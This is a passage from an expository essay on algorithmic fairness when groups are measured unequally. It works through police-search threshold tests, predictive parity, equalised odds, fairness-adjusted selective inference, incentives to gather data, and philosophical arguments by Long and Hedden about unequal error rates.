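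To see whether this happens in practice, they analysed 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014. They also devised a "threshold test", which estimates how likely officers must think a driver is to have contraband before they search.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated search threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
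| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The estimated threshold for black drivers is less than half the threshold for white drivers, even though their hit rates are close, which the outcome test takes as a sign of little discrimination. The test wrongly suggests discrimination against Asian drivers, because their hit rate is lower than that of white drivers while their estimated threshold is about the same.

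In Raleigh, the outcome test wrongly suggested bias against white drivers, because officers found contraband in 16 percent of their searches of black drivers and 13 percent of their searches of white drivers. The threshold test estimated the search threshold at 6 percent for black drivers and 9 percent for white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues think that officers could more easily tell which black drivers had contraband, perhaps because more of it was in plain view. Stops of black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search because an officer had seen suspected contraband, and such searches found contraband 52 percent of the time. In the terms used here, black drivers in Raleigh were the better-measured group, and their hit rate was higher even though their search threshold was lower.

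These thresholds are estimates from a model. For each race in each department, the model has three unknowns (the threshold, and the average and spread of drivers' chances of carrying contraband) but only two observed figures, the search rate and the hit rate. To estimate all three, it assumes that the average and the spread each combine one component for the driver's race with another for the department. The fitted model reproduced the search rates almost perfectly and the hit rates to within about 3 percentage points. But a good fit doesn't prove that the thresholds are right, because different thresholds can produce the same two figures. Simoiu and colleagues demonstrate this with two invented situations. In both, officers search 71 percent of red drivers with a hit rate of 39 percent, and 64 percent of blue drivers with a hit rate of 44 percent. The threshold for red drivers is 30 percent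 in both situations, but the threshold for blue drivers is 35 percent in one and 25 percent in the other, where blue drivers' chances of carrying contraband are more spread out. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) nevertheless prefers the threshold test to the outcome test for data from across the United States.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, consider the threshold test too sensitive to the exact form of its model. Their alternative uses the two observed rates directly, so a lender fails if it approves one group less often and that group's borrowers repay more often. They prove that this result is correct whenever the two groups' scores have a monotone likelihood ratio, the condition that Camp used for error rates. For police searches, the test indicates discrimination if one group has a higher search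 rate and a lower hit rate. In 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian agencies in 2022, the test indicated discrimination against black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies were biased against white people compared with black people.

Gaebler and Goel warn that their test can fail when one group is much easier to judge, and it does fail in the hiring example. An employer who follows the lenient rule, hiring everyone with an unclear result, takes 70 people from group A and 90 from group B. Of those hired, 71 percent are qualified in group A and 56 percent in group B. Group A has the lower hiring rate and the higher success rate, so the test would indicate discrimination against group A, although the employer applied the same threshold to everyone.

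### Enforcing the criterion on the two-group test

Suppose that a regulator now requires this employer, or a court that uses the same kind of test, to have equal false discovery rates. Under the lenient rule, the rate is 0.29 in group A and 0.44 in group B. The decision-maker can raise the first rate or lower the second:

| | Selected from A: positive / negative | Selected from B: positive / negative | False discovery rate: A, B |
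|---|---|---|---|
| No criterion | 50 / 20 | 50 / 40 | 0.29, 0.44 |
| Parity at 0.44 | 50 / 40 | 50 / 40 | 0.44, 0.44 |
| Parity at 0.29 | 50 / 20 | 17 / 7 | 0.29, 0.29 |

Equalising the false discovery rates at 0.44 means selecting 20 of the 30 people in group A who are known to be negative. Equalising them at 0.29 means selecting only a sixth of the 80 unclear cases in group B, or about 13 people.

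If selection means detention before trial, both routes favour group B over group A. Parity at 0.44 means jailing 20 people in group A who the court knows would not reoffend. Parity at 0.29 leaves group A unchanged but means releasing about 67 people from group B, half of whom would reoffend. The court then jails 40 percent of the people in group A who would not reoffend and 13 percent of those in group B. A defendant with an unclear result is certain to be jailed if he is in group A but has a one-in-six chance of jail if he is in group B.

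If selection means a loan, both routes favour group A over group B. At 0.44, the lender gives loans to 20 people in group A who it knows will default, which favours group A if they are better off with a loan they can't repay. At 0.29, it refuses about 67 people in group B, half of whom would have repaid. Every reliable borrower in group A still gets a loan, but only a third of those in group B do. Group B loses these loans because the lender has poor data about its members.

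Equal false discovery rates therefore penalise the group that supplies more information if the decision is a burden, and favour it if the decision is a benefit. Equalised odds doesn't follow this pattern, because its effect on group A also depends on which errors the decision-maker adds.

The choice between the two routes depends on how the decision-maker weighs correct selections against mistaken ones. Parity at 0.44 adds 20 mistaken selections. Parity at 0.29 gives up about 33 correct selections but avoids 33 mistaken ones. When the groups are the same size, parity at 0.44 is better if the benefit of a correct selection is more than 1.6 times the harm of a mistaken one. A court that cares far more about holding reoffenders than about sparing harmless people would therefore choose to jail the 20 people it knew to be harmless. The counts for the two groups would then be identical, so the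 court would satisfy predictive parity, equalised odds and demographic parity in an audit.

A third route would reverse the pattern. The decision-maker could reach parity at 0.44 by turning away 25 of the 30 people in group A whom it knows to be positive. This would free people certain to reoffend in a bail case and refuse the safest borrowers in a lending case. But a decision-maker that considers unclear cases worth selecting would always lose more by giving up these 25 correct selections than by making 20 mistaken ones.

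The pattern also depends on group A having the lower false discovery rate to begin with. Patty and Penn show that in their model a more conclusive test raises the positive predictive value if the employer treats unclear results the same way. If the employer hires nobody with an unclear result, both false discovery rates are zero, so enforcing the criterion changes nothing.

With other kinds of information, the better-measured group can have the higher false discovery rate. Suppose two groups both have group B's test results, and an employer requires at least a two-thirds chance that an applicant is qualified. It hires the 10 applicants in each group who are certain to be qualified. It then interviews the 80 unclear cases in one group and finds that 40 have a 70 percent chance of being qualified and 40 have a 30 percent chance. Hiring the first 40 brings in 28 qualified people and 12 unqualified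 ones, so the group's false discovery rate rises from 0 to 0.24. Predictive parity would now push the employer to be stricter with the interviewed group or more lenient with the other.

### The best decision rules under predictive parity

A decision-maker with detailed scores can satisfy the criterion in many more ways than the three-result test allows. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, worked out which way is most profitable. They first found the most profitable rule for a given positive predictive value, then chose the most profitable value.

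The first step is simpler than it looks. If a correct selection is worth α and a mistaken one is worth β (usually a negative number), selecting n people with a positive predictive value of v is worth

n × (αv + β(1 − v)).

With v fixed, every selection of n people is worth the same. If n is also fixed, the decision-maker has no financial reason to care how many of the n come from each group, so predictive parity alone does not protect a group from getting very few places. If n is free and selection is profitable on average, the decision-maker wants to select as many people from each group as possible while keeping the average score of those selected from that group at v.

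When v is above a group's base rate, the largest such selection starts with the highest scores and moves down until the average falls to v, which is an ordinary threshold. When v is below the base rate, selecting everybody would make the average too high, so the decision-maker has to leave some people out. Leaving out those with the *highest* scores keeps the most people. The rule then becomes an upper limit on scores, and the decision-maker selects the group's least promising members while refusing its most promising ones.

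Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated lender who earns 7 from a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, and so would normally approve anyone with at least a 30 percent chance of repaying. One group has a base rate of 39 percent, and the other, which is a tenth of the size, has a base rate of 60 percent. At the 30 percent threshold, their positive predictive values are 0.51 and 0.63. Changing the threshold for the large group affects ten times as many people, so the lender changes it only slightly and settles on a positive predictive value of 0.56 for both groups. This is below the small group's base rate, so the lender approves everyone in that group with less than an 84 percent chance of repaying and refuses everyone above that. When the groups are the same size, the best shared value is 0.60, and the lender approves people above a threshold in both groups, which is 44 percent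 for the group with the lower base rate and 8 percent for the other.

Unequal measurement alone can't produce an upper limit. A lender that selects from the top always has a positive predictive value at least as high as the group's base rate, and the best common value lies between the values that the two groups would have without the criterion. If the base rates are equal, the common value therefore can't fall below them. The lender achieves parity by lowering the threshold for the group with the higher positive predictive value and raising it for the other. Another simulation comes close to this case, with base rates of 58 and 60 percent. The scores in the first group are more spread out and explain about 24 percent of the variance in repayment, compared with 17 percent in the second. Under parity, the threshold is 27 percent for the first group and 33 percent for the second. It is therefore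 easier for members of the better-measured group to get a loan, and they would be easier to detain if the decision were about bail.

Baumann and colleagues also trained a model on ProPublica's data and compared white defendants with all others. In one version, the court considered releasing a reoffender ten times as bad as detaining someone who would not reoffend. Without a fairness criterion, it would detain everyone with at least a 15 percent risk of reoffending, and its positive predictive value would be 0.42 for white defendants and 0.50 for non-white defendants. Under predictive parity, the best thresholds were 27 percent for white defendants and 5 percent for non-white defendants, so the court would detain nearly every non-white defendant. Both groups then had a positive predictive value of 0.49. This is also the base rate for non-white defendants, so the largest selection of them with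 that average risk is almost the whole group. The result comes mostly from unequal base rates, but it shows that predictive parity can badly harm a disadvantaged group when the decision is a burden.

Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) proved in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* that the most accurate rules under predictive parity apply an ordinary threshold to each group when the groups' overall performance differs only moderately. When it differs widely, the criterion can produce unfairness within a group. Requiring equal false omission rates as well makes such unfairness unavoidable. Baumann and colleagues proved that the best rules then pass over some people in favour of others who are no more promising, in every group except one.

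### Controlling the false selection rate

All these rules require a yes or no decision for everyone. Rava, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved*, instead let the algorithm leave difficult cases undecided, so that a person can review them or ask for more information. Their method, fairness-adjusted selective inference, limits the false selection rate in each group. When the algorithm selects people for one class, such as likely reoffenders, this rate is the average false discovery rate over repeated samples. The method is designed to leave as few cases undecided as possible within that limit.

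It first divides past records into a training set and a calibration set, and trains any model on the training set. It then gives each new person an "R-value", which estimates the false selection rate that would result if the cutoff were that person's own score, s:

R = (share of the group's calibration set that scored at least s and turned out negative) / (share of the group's new cases that score at least s).

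For example, if the first share is 6 percent and the second is 30 percent, the R-value is 0.2, so about 20 percent of the selections at that cutoff would be mistakes. (The full formula adds one to some of the counts, and a further step ensures that a higher score never gives a worse R-value.) With a limit of 25 percent, the algorithm selects everyone whose R-value is at most 0.25. The R-value cutoff is the same for all groups, but the corresponding cutoffs for the original scores usually differ.

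Rava and colleagues proved that the false selection rate in each group is at most the chosen limit multiplied by a factor that is normally close to 1. The factor is the expected ratio of the share of negative people in the new cases to their share in the calibration set. A more cautious version of the method removes the factor but leaves more cases undecided. The proof holds for small samples and for any model, since a poor model only increases the number of undecided cases. It requires the calibration records and the new cases to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same population. A change in policing or the economy could break this assumption.

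On the COMPAS data, with limits from 15 to 30 percent, the adjusted method kept the false selection rate at the limit for both black defendants and everyone else. A method that ignored race when setting its cutoff left almost the same number of cases undecided, but its rate was below the limit for black defendants and above it for everyone else. In census data on 32,561 people, the adjusted method controlled the rate for both women and men when predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year, though at some limits it left slightly more cases undecided. None of these experiments isolates the effect of unequal measurement, because the simulations varied the base rate, and in the census data 11 percent of women and 31 percent of men earned more than $50,000.

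The hiring example shows more clearly how the method would treat a better-measured group. An unclear result has an R-value of 0.29 in group A and 0.44 in group B. If an employer uses the method to choose whom to hire, with a limit of 30 percent, it hires all 40 of the unclear cases in group A and none of the 80 in group B. Group A is again better off if the decision is a benefit and worse off if it is a burden. But the method sends group B's unclear cases to review instead of refusing them, and the review could supply the information missing from the test.

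A limit is also less demanding than equality. Under a limit of 45 percent, the employer would hire the unclear cases from both groups, and group A's rate could stay at 0.29 without the employer needing to hire anyone it knew to be unqualified. With more detailed scores, however, the rates tend to become equal, because using the whole allowance in every group leaves the fewest cases undecided. For the better-measured group, this can mean selecting people whom a single threshold would have excluded.

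Rava and colleagues treat an undecided case as a missed opportunity, which is much less serious than a mistake. That is reasonable for a loan application that needs one more document. But a defendant whose case is undecided must be either released or detained in the meantime, so somebody has to make a provisional decision. The experiments also count undecided cases for all groups together, which could hide a large difference between groups. In the hiring example with a limit of 30 percent, 30 people in group A and 90 in group B would be left undecided.

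## Do the criteria encourage or discourage the gathering of better information?

A human review can supply information that a test missed, but somebody has to pay for it. Hardt and colleagues argued that equalised odds gives the decision-maker a reason to pay. A lender that maximises profit may decide that a small group isn't worth learning to classify, and refuse most of its members, including reliable borrowers. Equalised odds shifts the loss from those borrowers to the lender, because the lender's decisions about everybody can be no more accurate than its decisions about the group it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues thought the lender should bear the loss, since a company can invest in better classification and the people it classifies cannot.

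Equalised odds may also discourage the gathering of better information. A group that supplies more information, for instance by keeping longer credit records, would normally get more accurate decisions. Equalised odds removes both this benefit and the lender's reason to ask for the information.

### What one more useful fact is worth

The hiring example can test both arguments. As before, the test is conclusive for 60 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, and the employer gains 1 from a good hire and loses 2 from a bad one, so it follows the strict rule. Suppose that a new question makes the test conclusive for another 10 percent of one group, half of them qualified. The employer's profit then rises by these amounts:

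| Rule | 100 in each group: better data on A | 100 in each group: better data on B | 900 in A, 100 in B: better data on A | 900 in A, 100 in B: better data on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No criterion | 5 | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| Equalised odds | 0 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Equal opportunity | 0 | 10 | 40 | 10 |

Without a criterion, better data on either group let the employer find and hire five more qualified people in every 100. Under equalised odds, better data on group A lead to no extra hires, because the employer already has to turn away 20 of the 30 people in group A whom it knows to be qualified and would have to turn away the next five as well. Better data on group B lead to twice as many extra hires as they would without the criterion, because the employer can hire five more people from group B and five more from group A whom it already knew to be qualified.

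Both arguments are therefore correct, but they apply to different groups. Under equalised odds, an employer gains from better data on the worse-measured group but no longer gains from better data on the other. The gain is largest when the worse-measured group is a small minority. With 900 applicants in group A, ten more conclusive results in group B let the employer hire 50 more qualified people, 45 of them from group A. Hardt and colleagues expected this, and noted that under equalised odds the loss from classifying a small group badly is not proportional to the group's size.

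The values for equalised odds are zero because raising the higher ROC curve changes nothing. If the curves cross, better data on group A can still help wherever its curve is lower. A question that is informative about both groups is also worth asking.

Equal opportunity preserves more of the value of better data on group A, but only if group A is large enough or a bad hire costs little enough. Suppose the data lets the employer find and hire five more qualified people in group A, for a gain of 5. To raise group B's true positive rate to match, it must hire ten more of group B's unclear cases, half of them unqualified, at a net cost of 5. With groups of equal size, the gain and the cost cancel. With 900 people in group A, the gain is 45 and the cost is still 5, so the employer keeps most of the gain. If a bad hire cost 1.5 instead of 2, the data would be worth 2.5 even with groups of equal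 size. If a bad hire cost more than 2, an employer with groups of equal size would refuse the extra people from group A, and the data would again be worth nothing.

Predictive parity affects an employer that follows the lenient rule, but not this employer, whose false discovery rate is zero in both groups. Suppose the groups are the same size, a good hire brings in 2 and a bad hire costs 1. Without a criterion, better data on either group prevent five bad hires, so they are worth 5. Under predictive parity, the employer raises group A's false discovery rate to group B's by hiring people it knows to be unqualified, so better data on group A are worth nothing and better data on group B are worth 10. If a good hire brings in only 1.5, the employer instead achieves parity by being stricter with group B. Better data on group A are then worth 3.8, but they also lower the false discovery rate that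 group B has to match, so the number hired from group B falls from about 23 to 19.

### When it pays to stop collecting data

Data usually cost money. Suppose the employer must pay 3 to make the test conclusive for 10 more people in a group of 100. Without a criterion, the employer would buy the improvement for both groups, since each improvement earns it 5. Under equalised odds, it would first buy better data on group B, paying 3 and earning 10 each time, until the test was equally good for both groups. After that, it would have to improve the test for both groups together, paying 6 and earning 10 each time. If group B's data are as easy to improve as group A's, the criterion works as Hardt and colleagues hoped.

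If nobody can improve group B's data, the employer does best to let group A's data get worse. Reducing the share of conclusive results in group A from 60 to 20 percent saves the employer 12, while its profit from hiring stays at 20 and group B gains nothing. An auditor would see the same error rates as if the employer had collected the extra information about group A and then discarded it in post-processing. A real lender might keep collecting the data for other purposes, such as detecting fraud, so the criterion won't always have this effect.

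Much therefore depends on why predictions are worse for group B. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide a gap in error rates into three parts. *Noise* is the error that remains when a model makes the best possible use of the available features, and only new features can reduce it. *Variance* is error due to the particular training sample, and more records reduce it. *Bias*, in the statistical sense, is error due to a model too simple to fit the group, and a more flexible model reduces it. They prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected errors unless its developer obtains more information or deliberately adds bias or variance. In the hiring example, the gap is all noise, because the employer already makes the best possible use of the test and still decides wrongly about 20 percent of group A and 40 percent of group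 B.

To see how much more records would help, Chen and colleagues train a model on samples of increasing size and fit the curve

error = αn^(−β) + δ

for each group, where n is the number of records. The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited records. They applied this to census data on who earns more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40 percent, and they estimated that unlimited records would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points. But they also estimated a remaining gap of 8 points in false positive rates, which is no smaller than the gap they measured with the data they had (11.1 percent for men and 3.3 percent for women). Far more men than women in these data earn over $50,000, so part of that gap comes from base rates, and more records can't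 remove it.

Chen and colleagues' method can also show where to look for new features. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41 percent of high-earning women but 16 percent of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54 percent of high-earning women and 46 percent of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case finer job categories could help.

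The hospital study by Chen and colleagues comes closer to a case of unequal measurement alone. They predicted deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates (10.3 and 10.9 percent), but the model's error rates for them differed greatly. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12 to 30 percent across five ethnic groups, which suggests that the hospital should look for better information about cancer patients first. Chen and colleagues consider it unethical to equalise such errors by randomising predictions about how ill people are. In a third study, which predicted the ratings in book reviews, they estimated that more reviews of books by women could remove the whole gap in error between male and female authors. The three cases support checking the cause of a gap before applying post-processing, but more records were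 clearly sufficient only in the book-review study.

### Adding information instead of adjusting decisions

More information doesn't always lead to better decisions. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* gives an example with two calibrated scores for the same people, half of whom would repay. The first score gives 60 percent of them a one-third chance of repaying and the rest a three-quarters chance. The second gives a quarter of them no chance and the rest a two-thirds chance. The second score is more informative, explaining 33 percent of the variance in repayment compared with 17 percent for the first. But a lender that requires at least a 70 percent chance of repayment would approve 40 percent of the people if it used the first score and nobody if it used the second.

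The paper therefore studies a stricter kind of improvement, called a refinement. A new calibrated score refines an old one if, among people with the same old score, the new scores average to that old score. The extra question in the hiring example is a refinement because it changes some people's scores from 0.5 to 1 and an equal number from 0.5 to 0. At any fixed approval rate, a refined score has a true positive rate and a positive predictive value at least as high as before, and a false positive rate no higher. A developer can produce a refinement from two calibrated scores by grouping people who have the same pair of scores and giving everyone in a group a new score equal to the share of that group with the positive outcome.

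The main theorem applies to a lender that maximises its profit, minimises a disparity or maximises the benefit to a group, subject to limits on the other two. The disparity can be in approval rates, true positive rates or false positive rates, but only one at a time. If the lender refines the score for both groups, the best result it can achieve never gets worse, because it can always ignore the new information and decide as it did before. The same reasoning extends to equalised odds if the lender may randomise.

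A refined score that is never worse may also be no better, as with group A's data under equalised odds. The theorem shows that refining the score does not harm the lender's chosen goal, but not that the lender will gain enough to cover the cost. Refining the score can also leave borrowers worse off if the lender's goal is profit and nothing protects their benefit. A score can be a refinement for the population as a whole while losing all its information about one group, so a developer has to check each group separately.

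Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, proposes gathering extra data specifically about a disadvantaged group, a strategy she calls "affirmative information". Her theorem concerns groups with different base rates and an imperfect predictor. For the group with the lower base rate to have a true positive rate at least as high as the other group's, at least one of two conditions must hold. Either its members make up a larger share of the people approved than of the people who would repay, or its decisions are more accurate, with a higher negative predictive value and a positive predictive value at least as high. The second condition follows partly from the identity

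true positive rate = positive predictive value × approval rate / base rate.

If the group is not over-represented among approvals, its ratio of approval rate to base rate is no higher than the other group's, so only a higher positive predictive value can compensate. The altered loan table only just meets the second condition. Blue applicants are a third of the repayers and a third of those approved, the positive predictive values are equal, and the negative predictive value is 0.73 for the blue group and 0.50 for the orange group.

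Reich compared affirmative information with affirmative action in a simulation based on a US Census Bureau survey. The models predicted whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills in 2016, using their answers from two years earlier. About 93 percent of people who had studied beyond high school could pay, compared with 89 percent of the others. A basic model using only total assets, total debt and monthly income gave the less educated group a lower true positive rate at every cutoff. Affirmative action lowered that group's cutoff until the true positive rates matched. Affirmative information kept the same cutoff for everyone but used many more variables to score the less educated group.

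Affirmative information led to a higher share of repaid loans at every cutoff. Before the lender adjusted its cutoffs, it raised the less educated group's true positive rate by less than affirmative action did. Reich then let the lender choose new cutoffs to maximise its profit. Under affirmative action, the lender became stricter overall, so the two groups' rates met between their earlier levels, and lending stopped once a default cost about 45 times what a repaid loan earned. Under affirmative information, the more educated group's rate hardly changed, and the less educated group's rate was higher than under affirmative action unless defaults were very cheap. When defaults are cheap and the cutoff is low, better data can move as many people below the cutoff as above it.

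The simulation is encouraging, but it favours affirmative information in two ways. The data cost nothing, and the lender used the larger set of variables only for the less educated group, although it would normally want to use them for everyone. The gain in accuracy was also small, with the average squared error for the less educated group falling from 0.098 to 0.092. Since 89 percent of the group paid, giving everyone in it a score of 0.89 would also produce an error of about 0.098, so the basic model explained almost none of the variance and the richer one only about 6 percent.

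A lender that would profit from such data is probably already buying them, so a policy matters when the data cost more than the lender would gain. Equalised odds and equal opportunity both raise the value to the lender of data on group B, so those data are less likely to cost more than the lender would gain from them.

### When places are scarce

Unequal information has a much larger effect at a clinic with a fixed number of appointments than for the employers and lenders discussed so far, who could choose how many people to accept. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) simulates two groups of equal size whose predicted risks both centre on 5 percent, with twice the variance in one group. When there are places for only 1 percent of the population, that group gets more than 80 percent of them. This simulation replaced negative risks with zero, which gave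 the groups slightly different base rates. A second simulation kept the base rates equal and gave one group ten times the variance. That group gets every place if the aim is to reach as many people with the condition as possible.

Equal opportunity reverses the result. Suppose a clinic has 100 appointments to divide between two groups of equal size and base rate. Because the clinic knows less about group B, only 10 percent of the people it would select from that group have the condition, compared with 40 percent from group A. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so the clinic must find the same number of cases in each group. To do this, it must give 20 appointments to group A and 80 to group B, finding eight cases in each.

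Bachmat and Livni Navon prove a general version of this result. Suppose the base rates are equal and, for every high level of predicted risk, the share of people above it is at least as large in group A as in group B. Equal opportunity then gives group B at least as many places per person as group A. In their second simulation, it gave almost three-quarters of the places to the group with less varied predictions. It also cut the number of cases found from 1.6 to 1.1 per 10,000 people, out of about 23. (The paper's text gives these counts per 1,000, but its decimals imply 10,000.) As the information about group B gets worse, nearly all the places can go to people who don't have the condition, so the ratio of cases lost to cases still found has no upper limit.

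To limit this loss, they propose "achievable equal opportunity". This criterion requires the clinic to find, in each group, the same fraction of the cases it could find if it gave that group every place. With two groups, the clinic always finds at least half as many cases as it would without a criterion. They prove the same guarantee for two groups of equal size under *proportional fairness*, which maximises a weighted sum of the logarithms of the groups' rates of cases found.

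The clinic's reasons to gather data also change. The last two columns below show how many more cases it would find if better data raised one group's success rate by 10 percentage points:

| Rule | Places for A / B | Cases found | Better data on A | Better data on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most cases | 100 / 0 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 / 80 | 16 | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| Achievable equal opportunity | 50 / 50 | 25 | 5 | 5 |

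Without a criterion, the clinic has no reason to learn more about group B until the new information would let some of its members compete with group A's for places. Equal opportunity corrects this neglect, which worried Hardt and colleagues. But equal opportunity also removes almost all the value of better data on group A, and such data would reduce group A's places from 20 to about 17. Under the achievable version, the clinic gains equally from better data on either group in this example.

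### People who choose what to disclose

Hardt and colleagues assumed that the people being classified cannot improve the classification, but some can do so by sharing more data. *I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) studies the choice to share data, using the example of a health insurer that offers customers a fitness app. Fitter people are more likely to use the app, so the insurer can infer that customers who decline it are less fit on average. An ordinary model makes this inference automatically, which penalises people for withholding data.

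The researchers measured the penalty by comparing an ordinary model with one built without the optional information. On the COMPAS data, the share of favourable predictions for people whose number of previous offences was missing fell from 51 to 33 percent. For people whose education was missing in the census data, the share predicted to earn more than $50,000 fell from 13.9 to 11.4 percent. Established fairness constraints did not remove the penalty. Its size depends on the researchers' assumptions, though, because in six of the eight data sets they hid information at random, with a probability that depended on its value. The other two data sets had values that were really missing, but they described a water treatment plant and horses with colic, so the gaps did not come from people withholding information about themselves.

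Leemann and colleagues propose a rule called Protected User Consent. People who share the optional data get the best prediction based on it. People who don't share get the best prediction for everyone with the same basic data, including those who shared. To train such a model, a developer adds a copy of each sharer's record with the optional data removed. In their example, three customers live in the same state and have the same plan. Two share their fitness scores and cost $3,000 and $5,000 to treat, and the third shares nothing and costs $64,000. An ordinary model would predict $64,000 for a customer who shares nothing. With the two extra copies, the prediction is the average of all three costs, $24,000.

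This rule is provably at least as accurate as any other rule that ignores whether a person withheld data. The result also holds if people share only when it lowers their premium, as long as the insurer keeps the basic prediction for everyone else. People are then rewarded for sharing favourable data without being penalised for withholding. On the COMPAS data with this kind of selective sharing, the error rate was 42.9 percent without the optional information, 40.9 percent under the rule and 36.7 percent for an ordinary model. The decision-maker therefore still benefits from the data but gives up most of the possible gain.

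The insurer in the example would have to raise premiums generally to pay for this protection. If it charged each customer the predicted cost, it would collect $32,000 and spend $72,000. The people who shared would pay part of the increase.

Group criteria change the reward for disclosure in a different way. In the hiring example, proof of being qualified guarantees a job under the strict rule on its own, but equalised odds reduces this to a one-in-three chance for members of group A. Those with an unclear result have no chance, so each person still has a reason to disclose. But the group gets ten jobs however many of its members disclose, so each new proof lowers the chances of the others who have supplied it. In group B, another qualified person who supplies proof gets a job and allows the employer to hire one more person from group A.

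Under the lenient rule, an unclear result is enough to get the job, so nobody gains by disclosing more, and a more conclusive test would mean fewer people are hired from group B. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* mentions research on groups that hide information for this reason. If the decision is detention, however, defendants with unclear results go to jail, so those who can prove that they would not reoffend have a strong reason to do so. Without a fairness criterion, the proof would free them, but under equalised odds it would give a defendant in group A only a one-in-three chance of release.

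## Are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

Under the strict rule in the hiring example, a qualified applicant from group A gets the job 60 percent of the time and an equally qualified applicant from group B only 20 percent of the time, although the employer holds both to the same standard. Whether anybody should give something up to close this gap depends on whether it wrongs the applicant from group B. Most philosophers who have written about unequal error rates had COMPAS in mind, where the gap comes mainly from base rates. An argument that succeeds in that case may fail when the gap comes from a test that works badly for one group.

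### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that a judge or lender cannot know outcomes in advance and so exposes everyone to the risk of a mistaken decision. A fair procedure gives proper weight to everyone's interests through the threshold it sets. The worse a wrongful detention is, the higher the threshold for detention should be, just as the employer's threshold rises with the cost of a bad hire. Groups for whom mistakes are equally bad should face the same threshold. If detention before trial does more damage to black defendants and their communities, as Long thinks likely, a different threshold for them may be justified.

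Calibration matters on this view because a miscalibrated score can lead a judge to apply different risk thresholds to different groups without noticing. Suppose a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80 percent chance of rearrest for white defendants but 60 percent for black ones. A judge who detained everyone with that score would accept a 20 percent risk of wrongly detaining a white defendant but a 40 percent risk for a black one.

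To show that false positive rates are different, Long describes a teacher who grades 30 papers in each of two sections. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in Section 2 the numbers are reversed. In both sections, 80 percent of the Bs that the teacher gives are deserved. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 in Section 2, four of them wrongly. So 10 percent of the students who deserve an A get a B in Section 1, compared with 40 percent in Section 2. Filbert, who wrongly got a B in Section 2, complains that he was four times as likely to be misgraded as he would have been in the other section. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been there, since the teacher would have graded his paper in the same way. The general argument has three premises:

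1. A higher false positive rate in their own group gives people no reason to wish they belonged to the other group.
2. If an inequality gives people no such reason, they have no complaint of procedural unfairness based on it.
3. If nobody in a group has such a complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair to that group.

The first premise relies on a detail missing from the example. A teacher who misgrades 40 percent of the A papers in one section and 10 percent in the other can be applying a single standard only if the A papers in Section 2 are harder to recognise. Filbert's paper would then get the same grade in either section. Di Bello and Gong, in *Informational Richness and its Impact on Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that the grade would be the same because the section has no causal influence on the grading. In the hiring example, the group does have an influence,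 so a qualified applicant from group B has a good reason to wish she were in group A, where the test would have been three times as likely to prove her qualified. Long's argument therefore doesn't cover unequal measurement. Long does recognise two complaints that might apply there: that a procedure imposes more risk than it needs to, and that someone chose a calibrated score in order to disadvantage a group.

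Long also argues that requiring equal false positive rates leads to implausible recommendations. If unequal rates were unfair, fairness would always give some reason to raise the threshold for the group with the higher rate. Suppose a city used COMPAS to give cash to everyone at high risk of rearrest. Raising the threshold for black defendants, who have the higher false positive rate, would make it harder for them to get the money than for white defendants with the same risk. A defender of the criterion can reply that false positives matter only when they hurt people, and that a false positive here gives a person money intended for someone else. This reply allows the criterion to apply to bail decisions, but it concedes that what matters is the harm of a mistake, which Long's thresholds already take into account.

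Another defence treats equal false positive rates as a form of equal opportunity. Long answers it with a caving trip that only people under six feet tall can join. The organisers know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough, but they have only 120 places. A fair lottery gives each eligible person a 20 percent chance of missing out (30 in 150, though the paper prints 25 percent), so the same share of eligible men and eligible women stay at home. These equal shares resemble equal false positive rates, but the organisers can achieve them only because they know who is eligible. A court doesn't know which defendants would stay out of trouble, so it can equalise the rates only by treating people with the same estimated risk differently.

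Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. Each wrongful detention may do more damage when a community suffers many of them, and outsiders may draw harmful conclusions about a group whose members are often detained. Both are reasons to raise the threshold for that group, but they depend on the harm, not on how its false positive rate compares with another group's.

### People, coins and rooms

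Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further and rejects almost every statistical criterion. In Hedden's example, each person receives a random coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm has to predict how each coin will land. It uses the number on the label as the score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and eight have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, ten have coins labelled 0.6 and ten have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in exactly these proportions, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The error rates are not:

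| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| False negative rate | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.875 | 0.60 |
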